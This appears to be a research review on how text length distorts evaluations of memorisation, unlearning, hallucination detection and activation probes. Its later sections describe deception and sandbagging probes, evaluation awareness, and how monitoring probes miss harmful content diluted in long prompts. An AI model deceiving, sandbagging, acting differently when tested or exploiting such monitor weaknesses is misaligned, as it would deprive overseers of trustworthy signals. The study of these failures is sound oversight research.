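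A model can also match a training text because the text was easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 matched controls from entries dated after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text with greedy decoding.

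| Target length | Training texts reproduced | Controls reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

The model reproduced one-token targets from training texts more often than longer ones, but it guessed the next token almost as often in texts it had never seen. Results from the training texts alone would therefore misleadingly suggest that it leaks most with one-token targets. With 50-token targets, it reproduced 37 training texts and one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The few long matches are much better evidence of memorisation than the many short ones. Subtracting the control rate from the training rate doesn't make the lengths comparable, because the difference peaked at about 10 percentage points with three-token targets and then shrank as both rates fell.

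Probabilities allow a fairer comparison. For each length, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ranked the 5,000 controls by the probability of their targets and used the fifth-highest value as the threshold. A new text from outside the training data would exceed it about 0.1% of the time (5 in 5,001). The threshold was 0.95 for 10-token targets and 0.0000089 for 50-token targets. After the expected false positives were subtracted, 1.06% of the training texts counted as memorised at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50.

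This reverses the conclusion from the raw rates. Both tests used the same model and passages, so the model had not memorised more at 50 tokens. Longer targets make memorised text easier to recognise because the probability of unfamiliar text falls faster with length than that of memorised text. Both percentages are lower bounds, since a memorised text can fall below the threshold.

Length normalisation would not have solved the problem. As average probabilities per token (geometric means), the two thresholds are 99.5% and 79%, so a common per-token threshold would be too lenient for short targets or too strict for long ones.

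Applying one probability threshold to whole targets of different lengths has the same weakness. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. For their 50-token targets, this requires an average probability of 87% per token. It would require only 50% for a 10-token target, and 93% for a 100-token target. Their main experiments, on 200 books and 14 models, all used 50-token targets, so the threshold was equally strict throughout.

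### Memorised text that is too unlikely to sample

A text can pass the threshold and still be almost impossible to obtain by sampling. The 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, and used a 2025 novel by the same author as the control. After the researchers removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage of the control had a probability above 10⁻²¹. Passages above 10⁻²¹ covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

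With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the figure fell to 12.3% of the book. The researchers therefore use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the threshold and is almost certain to appear within a stated number of attempts.

A longer target also needs a higher average probability per token to be reproduced within that number of attempts. For a 95% chance of success within 100,000 samples, the average must be 81% for a 50-token target and 90% for a 100-token target.

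### Unlearning and leak@k

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private facts or dangerous instructions. Researchers usually test it with greedy decoding, which gives only one answer to each question. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers instead and found that most unlearned models still produced the information.

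Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, S_k) ]

Each S is an answer's leakage score between 0 and 1. The researchers drew n = 200 answers to each question and used all of them to estimate leak@k for values of k up to 128. If the score is simply yes or no and c of the n answers leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

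where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no leak. For graded scores, the method makes this calculation at every possible cut-off between 0 and 1 and averages the results. Using every group makes the estimate less noisy than drawing k answers once and taking the highest score.

Suppose 4 of 200 answers leak. The estimate is 2% for one sample, 29% for 16 and 98% for 128.

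Unlearning can make a model look safe under greedy decoding by making the correct answer less likely than another answer, without making it very unlikely. One question in the study was about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the correct first digit a probability of only about 0.18. Sampling that digit was enough to bring back most of the answer, and after "£45.5" the final zero had a probability of 0.86.

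The next table shows results for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. The model had learned facts about 200 authors and then had to forget 20 of them. An automatic classifier checked whether each answer contained the correct information. NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model and trains it against the leaks this reveals.

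| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 56.5% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 49.6% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 48.0% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The second row is the baseline for the others. That model never saw the 20 authors, yet it scored 62.2% with 128 samples. Lucky guesses, classifier errors or both must explain this, so a score that rises with k doesn't by itself prove that a model still has the knowledge. NPO scores 12 points above the baseline, which suggests that some knowledge remained. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the baseline, so their totals are no evidence of remaining knowledge, although there could still be real leaks on individual questions. RULE scores so far below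 the baseline that it has probably taught the model to avoid the correct answers, which is different from never having learned them.

The ranking of methods can depend on k. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO with up to 64 samples but more with 128. Readers also cannot calculate leak@k from the average leakage rate. If every question had NPO's average rate of 20.6%, 16 samples would reveal 97.5% of the answers. The actual figure was 55.8%, because some questions leaked often and others rarely or never.

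Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly increased with k when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely.

### How answer length could affect leak@k

Two lengths could influence leak@k, and they could pull in opposite directions. A long correct answer is harder to reproduce in full, which should lower the score. A long response has more room to include the correct answer, which should raise it. If leaks occur at a steady rate h per 100 words, as in the formula from the previous section, k responses of L hundred words each contain at least one leak with probability

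1 − (1 − h)^(kL).

Doubling the length of the responses then has the same effect as doubling the number of samples. Comparing two unlearning methods with the same number of samples, k, would therefore be unfair if one method made the model write twice as much.

The scoring rule could add to this problem. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of questions about BBC articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the response in the right order, with no penalty for extra words. The correct answers are also only a few words long, which makes them easier to match by chance. For example, one question was which number would replace 666 on a bus line in Poland. A model trained without the article still produced the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

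Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report how leak@k varies with the length of the correct answer or the response, or what generation cap they used, so the size of any length effect in their results is unknown. They could measure the effect of response length without drawing new samples, by cutting all 200 stored responses to the same number of tokens and scoring them again. They could test the effect of answer length by sorting the questions by the length of the correct answer.

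Comparing the two benchmarks can't replace such a test, because they used different models, scoring rules and subject matter as well as different answer lengths. With 128 samples, BLUR-NPO scored 0.79 on MUSE-News, where correct answers are short, and 0.55 on TOFU, where they are full sentences.

A low score can also come from broken answers. When the researchers applied NPO to a model with hazardous biological knowledge, its free-form answers became gibberish and its leakage score was zero at every k.

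### When length, sample count or both must be equal

For a single text, the model with the higher probability of reproducing it per attempt is more likely to reproduce it at any number of samples. For a collection of texts, the ranking of two models can change with the number of samples. One model may reproduce a few texts easily and the rest never, while another has a small chance of reproducing each of many texts and overtakes the first only after many attempts.

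| Comparison | Equal target length? | Equal sample count? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models' probabilities of reproducing one text | Yes, the same text | No | The same prefix and sampling settings |
| The share of a collection that two models reproduce | Yes, the same texts | Yes | The same prefixes, sampling settings and required chance of success |
| Training texts and controls in one model | Yes | Only if the result comes from samples | Controls of the same kind |
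| Memorisation measured at several target lengths | No, length is what varies | Only if the result comes from samples | A separate threshold for each length, with the same false-positive rate |
| leak@k for two unlearning methods | Yes, the same questions | Yes | Similar response lengths and a model trained without the data |
| leak@k on two benchmarks | Yes | Yes | The same scoring rule and a separate baseline for each benchmark |

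Comparisons between models should use the same target text, not just the same number of tokens, because tokenizers differ and "the next 50 tokens" can be a longer passage for one model than for another.

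## Uncertainty scores and hallucination detection

Language models sometimes state false things fluently, which researchers call hallucination. An uncertainty score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, using the model's probabilities, its activations or repeated samples. Answer length can distort a test of such a score because it can affect both the score and how the answers are graded.

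### How a benchmark tests an uncertainty score

A model answers questions that have known reference answers. The uncertainty method gives each answer a score g, and a separate correctness function compares the answer with the reference and marks it correct or incorrect. The benchmark then computes AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower g than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

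One of the simplest uncertainty scores is the negative of the probability the model gave to its whole answer. As with memorised text, this probability is the product of the token probabilities, so g = −(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L) for an answer of L tokens, and each extra token raises the uncertainty score. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a 12-token answer has 0.28, even if the model's confidence in the fact is the same in both.

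Dividing an uncertainty score by output length doesn't reliably remove its dependence on length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and mathematics. As answers grew longer, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose, but perplexity and average entropy per token, which both correct for length, tended to fall.

The marking can depend on length too. ROUGE-L, a common correctness function, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that series has c words, the answer n and the reference m, the usual version of the score is

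F1 = 2c / (n + m).

If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29. Researchers often count an answer as right only if it scores above a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5, and the full sentence would count as wrong at either one. With a one-word reference, no answer of more than three words can reach 0.5.

### Independent errors and shared errors

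Santilli and colleagues worked out how marking errors affect AUROC. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

When a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of methods stays the same apart from random noise.

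Errors in the correctness function can change how uncertainty methods rank if the errors are related to the score. In a set of 200 answers, with 50 in each combination of short or long and right or wrong, length is unrelated to correctness. A score that simply calls long answers uncertain therefore has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the correctness function marks half of the long right answers as wrong, a third of the 75 answers it marks right are long, compared with 60% of the 125 it marks wrong. The score's measured AUROC then rises to 0.63. The same errors would push the AUROC of a score that falls with length below its true value.

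### What changed when a judge marked the answers

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven correctness functions on four datasets of factual questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", the kind of answer ROUGE-L handles badly. The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function.

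Four people labeled each of 450 answers to test which functions could be trusted to mark answers correctly. An LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, came closest to the human labels. Answer length was competitive with actual uncertainty methods when the answers were marked by functions based on shared words or on similarity between numerical summaries of the texts. It ranked last when the LLM judge or AlignScore marked them.

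An LLM judge can be used to remove a length bias here, even though such judges can favour longer answers in open-ended comparisons. This judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer and only checks whether they mean the same thing, so extra detail gives an answer no advantage. The judge's mistakes are acceptable as long as they are mostly unrelated to the uncertainty scores.

The human check covered only short factual answers from Qwen2.5 7B, and the judge was a larger model from the same family. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

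The choice of correctness function can have a large effect on AUROC. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 on one set of Mistral's answers with ROUGE-L as the correctness function, but 0.584 with GPT-4o mini. Repeating sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised the first figure to 0.964.

### Length as a real sign of error

Length remains informative even with better marking. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, *The Illusion of Progress* found an average AUROC of 0.67 for length alone on Llama's answers and 0.69 on Mistral's, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups.

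*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) largely ruled out biased marking by using questions whose final answers a program can match exactly. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, probably because harder problems need longer solutions and produce more errors.

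A score can therefore look meaningful because it tracks length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on one mathematics benchmark with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. He recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside every new score. This baseline can be hard to beat even with recent models. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), for Gemma 4 12B, answer length separated questions with an uncertain image from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, while semantic entropy reached 0.77.

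A developer who only wants to flag likely errors can use length, but a researcher who claims that a score detects the model's uncertainty has to show that it also works among answers of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) did this in *U-Space* for three recent reasoning models on four benchmarks. They sorted the answers into ten bins by token count, calculated AUROC within each bin and averaged the results.

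| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 68.6% | 52.4% |
| TokUR (small random changes to the model's weights) | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| U-Lens (their own method) | 71.1% | 69.2% |

Output length and TokUR looked slightly better than semantic entropy at detecting hallucinations until the outputs being compared had similar lengths. TokUR then lost almost half its advantage over chance, while semantic entropy lost about a tenth.

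Length bins have to be narrow enough that answers in the same bin have similar lengths. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems made up of several language models, used only four bins, and length alone still had an AUROC of 56.0% within them, down from 66.3% without bins. A cap on generation length can make it impossible to compare answers this way. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's answers on one dataset reached the 256-token cap, so almost all of them were the same length.

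Vashurin and colleagues instead fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from answer length, then subtract the prediction from each answer's uncertainty score. Where quality also changes with length, they estimate that trend from answers of known quality and add it back. This preserves the part of the length trend that reflects quality, but only if the quality scores are not themselves biased by length.

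### Confidence in the first token

Another approach is to use a score that doesn't add or average anything over the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token that carries content, skipping openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

φ = 1 − H / log 100,

where H is the entropy of those probabilities. The value is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it spreads it evenly over all 100.

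Three models answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, and an LLM judge marked the answers. The average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

The model generates the first token before the answer's length is determined, but a score based on that token could still vary with length if the model begins long answers less confidently. A simple correlation can't show whether the score and length are related apart from correctness, because wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident. Gabriel and Wang therefore removed the linear effect of correctness from both the score and length, then correlated the residuals.

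| Dataset | Model | Correlation with length | After removing correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.11 | −0.05 |

Controlling for correctness removes nearly all of the relationship on PopQA, but more than two thirds of it remains for Llama and Mistral on TriviaQA. This may be because longer answers have more possible beginnings, or because the judge's mistakes left some of the effect of correctness in place. A correlation of −0.18 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation, so length is unlikely to explain much of the score's success. Calculating AUROC within length bins would test this more directly.

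### Does alignment make answers uniform?

Semantic entropy works only if a model's samples differ when it is uncertain. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) argues that alignment training, particularly preference training, often removes these differences. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and grouped answers whose pairs of adjacent characters overlapped by at least 40%. He then counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. For those questions, entropy calculated from the groups is zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

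In the main comparison, this happened on 28.5% of 200 questions for the aligned version of Qwen3-14B and on 1.0% for its base model. But Liu had capped the answers at 40 tokens, so he was mostly comparing their openings. He then tried longer caps with the aligned model on 50 questions.

| Generation cap | Average words | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
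| 40 tokens | 26.9 | 32% | 3.0 |
| 100 tokens | 68.8 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 200 tokens | 115.2 | 8% | 8.3 |

The base model stayed at about 0% throughout. Liu concludes that the effect persists at every length, but it shrank by three quarters between the shortest cap and the longest. He attributes part of the drop to his overlap measure, which he says gives longer answers lower similarity scores. The rest may be real, since answers that begin alike can differ in meaning later on.

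The remaining 8% is four questions. If the base model had no such questions, an exact test gives p ≈ 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance, although Liu reports it as significant. He also writes that five questions had a single group at all three caps, which is impossible if only four had a single group at 200 tokens.

Liu's abstract gives a much higher figure, 33.5% at 200 tokens, against 0% for the base model. The 33.5% comes from a different model, Mistral 7B, and a looser measure based on similarity of meaning, so it can't be compared with a base-model figure from the character measure. By the character measure, the aligned Mistral had a single group on only 1.0% of questions, even in the main comparison.

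The evidence still supports the narrower claim that alignment training can make short answers, or the openings of longer ones, much more alike. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen used the same length cap and is good evidence for this. The size of the effect depends on the model and its training. After preference training, the single-group rate was 4.0% for Zephyr and 0.5% for Tulu 3, compared with 0% for both base models.

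There is also independent evidence that later training reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports a 62% drop in a measure of variety in meaning between a base model and a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Average length did not predict variety across tasks. Length may still affect measured variety within a task, because common measures give shorter texts higher scores, as *Diverse, not Short* (2025) points out.

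The evidence suggests that sampling can still help detect errors in some aligned models. In Liu's own test of Mistral with a 200-token cap, two versions of semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.625 and 0.639. Semantic entropy also stayed well above chance in Braun and colleagues' length-controlled test on newer aligned models.

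## Activation probes for deception and evaluation awareness

An activation probe does not require a judge or repeated samples, but length can still distort its result. The pooling rule determines how a probe's score changes as the text gets longer.

### From token activations to one score

For each token, researchers take the activations at one layer, a vector x that often contains several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

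s = w · x + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise −log σ(s) for deceptive examples and −log(1 − σ(s)) for honest ones, where σ is the logistic function. A high score then means the activations resemble those in the deceptive examples.

An answer of n tokens has n such scores. Mean pooling averages them, which for a linear probe gives the same result as scoring the average activations. Max pooling takes the highest score, and last-token pooling uses only the final one. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with mean and last-token pooling.

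Suppose that ten neighbouring tokens score 5 and all the others score 0, and that attention pooling gives each of the ten tokens 20 times the weight of any of the others.

| Pooling rule | 50-token answer | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Attention | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens | 5 | 5 |

The mean falls tenfold although both answers contain the same ten suspicious tokens. Attention pooling reduces this dilution but doesn't prevent it.

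The maximum stays the same here only because every other token scores exactly 0. Real scores fluctuate, so a longer answer is more likely to contain a high score by chance. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the alarm threshold, independently of the others, a harmless answer of 50 tokens sets off a false alarm 4.9% of the time and one of 500 tokens 39% of the time. The scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so the real false alarm rate rises more slowly with length.

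If deceptive answers are longer than honest ones, max pooling can inflate a probe's AUROC, while mean pooling can lower it. Even if the two groups don't differ in length, a probe can fail in use because a threshold that works on short answers may be wrong for long ones, whether honest or deceptive.

Reading a fixed number of tokens, as the text classifier in the empathy experiment did, avoids dilution. But the activations can still contain information about length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a linear probe can predict from them how much of an answer remains. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) broke a small reasoning model's activations into separate features and found clusters that matched response length, which were weak in early layers and clearer in middle-to-late ones. If length differs between the training groups, a probe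 can learn to use this length information whatever the pooling rule.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on answers in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

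One training set paired simple factual statements with an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. The same statement followed both instructions, so the probe could not learn to separate the two groups by answer length. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement and trained the probe on the remaining tokens individually. Another training set used role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie or tell the truth. To score a new answer, the researchers averaged the scores of its tokens.

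The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used ordinary chat answers, unrelated to deception, as control data. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of these control answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

The control answers revealed a weakness that AUROC on honest and deceptive answers would not have shown. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), reports that the main probe gave much lower scores to the chat answers, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception rather than deception. The probe trained on role-playing separated honest from deceptive answers but did not separate deceptive answers from the chat controls.

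Apollo Research also lists cases in which the scores of individual tokens were reasonable but their mean was wrong. Dilution could cause such errors, but so could many mildly suspicious tokens in an honest answer. The false-alarm rate was set using chat data, and it may not hold for answers much longer or shorter than is typical of that data.

### A pooling test on sandbagging answers

In 2026, another researcher trained probes on Apollo's role-playing data and applied them to Apollo's sandbagging answers, in which a model deliberately underperforms. On five models smaller than Apollo's, the AUROC was 0.157 to 0.273, so the probes tended to score the honest answers as more deceptive. The researcher averaged over the whole answer, including reasoning that Apollo had left out, so this was not a direct replication.

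A follow-up tested whether the pooling rule mattered. The researcher replaced each of 912 answers with a short fixed sentence that stated only the option the model had chosen. One probe used activations averaged over the whole answer, and another used those of the last four tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Pooling rule | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
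|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher had chosen the analysis in advance, and correcting a mistake in the training data changed the difference only slightly, to 0.395. This is good evidence that the pooling rule can reverse the apparent effect of rewriting an answer.

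The result is not evidence that length caused the effect. The template shortened the answers, but it also removed the reasoning their labels were based on, made the wording uniform and moved the chosen option close to the end. Each pooling rule also had its own probe, so the comparison changed the probe's weights as well as the tokens it used. The result may not generalise either, since the template had almost no effect under whole-answer pooling in an exploratory test on Gemma 2 9B.

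Under whole-answer pooling, the AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428, which is closer to chance, as we would expect after removing most of the text that distinguished the two groups. The increase doesn't mean that the probe became better at finding deception. A cleaner test of length would keep the reasoning, vary only the amount of neutral text around it, and score every version with the same probe.

### Token selection across 2,000 probes

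A much larger experiment found that the choice of tokens had little effect on AUROC. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on contrasting instructions, as Apollo had. They varied the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens used, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
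|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The experiment was large and its results agreed across two quite different models, so it is strong evidence about where developers of such probes should spend effort. For example, a better-matched pair of instructions raised the AUROC on one set of lies told under pressure from 0.374 to 0.697.

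It is weaker evidence about length. The five selections were the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the chat-format tokens. None took a maximum or used only the last few words of the answer. The training statements were also short, so several of the selections must have overlapped heavily.

A share of variance also depends on the range of options. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, and some described behaviour that wasn't deceptive at all, so they were likely to produce very different probes. The small share for token selection is an average over all the test data. If one selection did better on long answers and worse on short ones, the two effects could largely cancel out.

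Comparisons that include max pooling show larger differences, but the better rule varies between studies. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination in long answers, max pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions.

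Differences in training may explain the disagreement. The first study fitted its probe only to the last token but applied it to every token. The second trained its detector to find useful tokens anywhere in an answer. On one model, the detector's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the token cap rose from 256 to 1,024. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the prompts and the share of hallucinated answers also differed between the two caps.

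### Probes on very long prompts

The clearest failures of pooling come from Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it read users' prompts. They used short prompts to train the probes and choose each probe's threshold, but the harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens. They built the long prompts by surrounding requests with code from public repositories.

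| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

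Both problems from the worked example appear here on a large scale. The mean missed almost every long attack because a few harmful sentences hardly changed it. The probe with 20 maxima caught every long attack but flagged most of the harmless prompts. It adds up the highest token scores from 20 learned directions, so accidental high scores accumulate. A version with fewer directions flagged only 7.76% of the harmless prompts.

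A probe that averages within short windows and then takes the highest average worked much better. A short attack still stands out in its own window, and averaging removes some of the noise that would otherwise raise the maximum. This probe did about as well on long prompts as one trained on them, without the 22-fold increase in training cost.

The long prompts also contained a lot of code, so length was not the only thing that changed. Still, the mean and the maximum produced opposite errors, as expected if longer prompts dilute the mean and give the maximum more chances to pick up an accidental high score. Unfamiliar code alone would not obviously cause both errors. The experiment tested prompts rather than answers, but pooling uses the same arithmetic for both.

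Better pooling can't fix every failure on long texts. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether an answer is correct often did badly on unfamiliar data, particularly long-form answers. New probes trained on each kind of data worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different form. Smaller changes in length may do little harm. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), probes trained on number sequences of length 10 to 20 were tested on shorter and longer sequences, and were only slightly less well calibrated there than probes trained on lengths from 3 to 40.

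### Padding prompts to equal length

One way to rule out length as a confounder is to add neutral text to the shorter prompts. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) did this when studying whether models process lies differently from honest answers. The lie prompts set up a fictional role-play and were longer than the honest prompts, which only asked a question.

Nyoma did not use a linear probe for this test. His measure, residual rank, describes how much of the variation in the activations lies outside their eight main directions. If the activations form a matrix with one row per token, and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its singular values in descending order, the residual rank is

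RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

This measure depends on length by construction. A text of eight tokens or fewer has a residual rank of zero, and adding varied text tends to raise the rank.

Nyoma padded the honest prompts for 20 geography facts with repetitions of "Note:" until they had as many tokens as the lie prompts. He used only one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B.

| Honest prompts | Residual rank, honest | Residual rank, lie | Ratio | AUROC |
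|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 | 1.0 |

The separation remained perfect, so token count cannot explain all of it. But the gap between the two averages shrank by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059. AUROC did not change because the two groups still didn't overlap.

Nyoma concludes that the remaining gap is due to deception and not length, but the test doesn't establish this. Repeating one word adds rows that are probably similar, so it should raise the residual rank less than the same amount of varied text. The lie prompts also shared a role-playing template that the honest prompts lacked. Nyoma warns that this template may explain a linear probe's perfect scores elsewhere in the study, and it may also explain the remaining gap here. Honest prompts with a role-play of the same length would be a much better control. The result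 is weak evidence about deception probes in general.

### Evaluation awareness and prompt length

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Some studies have trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' prompts and taken the probes' success as evidence of this awareness. Devbunova tested whether these probes detect the purpose of a prompt or only its format.

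The relevant length here is prompt length. The probes read Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so neither answer length nor pooling was involved.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts only 113, which would have let a probe succeed by detecting length. Devbunova removed this cue by histogram matching. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, then drew as many user prompts from each length range as there were questions in it. This produced two sets of 1,076 prompts with similar length distributions, although no prompt had a partner of exactly the same length.

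She then added two sets of prompts whose format did not match their purpose. One contained opening turns from a dialogue benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. For the other, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ordinary user prompts as benchmark questions. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the two matched sets | Probe trained on all four sets |
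|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Turns from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Length matching worked as intended, largely removing length as a cue, but the standard probe still relied on format, which was a stronger confounder. When user prompts were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark format, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

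The success of the probe trained on all four sets is less conclusive. Devbunova matched lengths only for the original two sets. The dialogue turns, labelled as tests, were shorter, and the rewritten prompts, labelled as ordinary use, were slightly longer. Length could therefore have helped this probe tell the groups apart. The style of the dialogue benchmark or of DeepSeek's rewriting could have helped too, because the held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Both probes classified every prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as ordinary use, so neither had learned to recognise tests in general.

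### Training data that separates lies from other cues

Researchers can choose training data in which the confounder doesn't predict the label, instead of correcting a probe's scores afterwards. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this for two confounders, obedience to instructions and how likely the model was to give an answer. They first built tests in which such cues pointed to the wrong label. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the formatting rule and the false one followed it.

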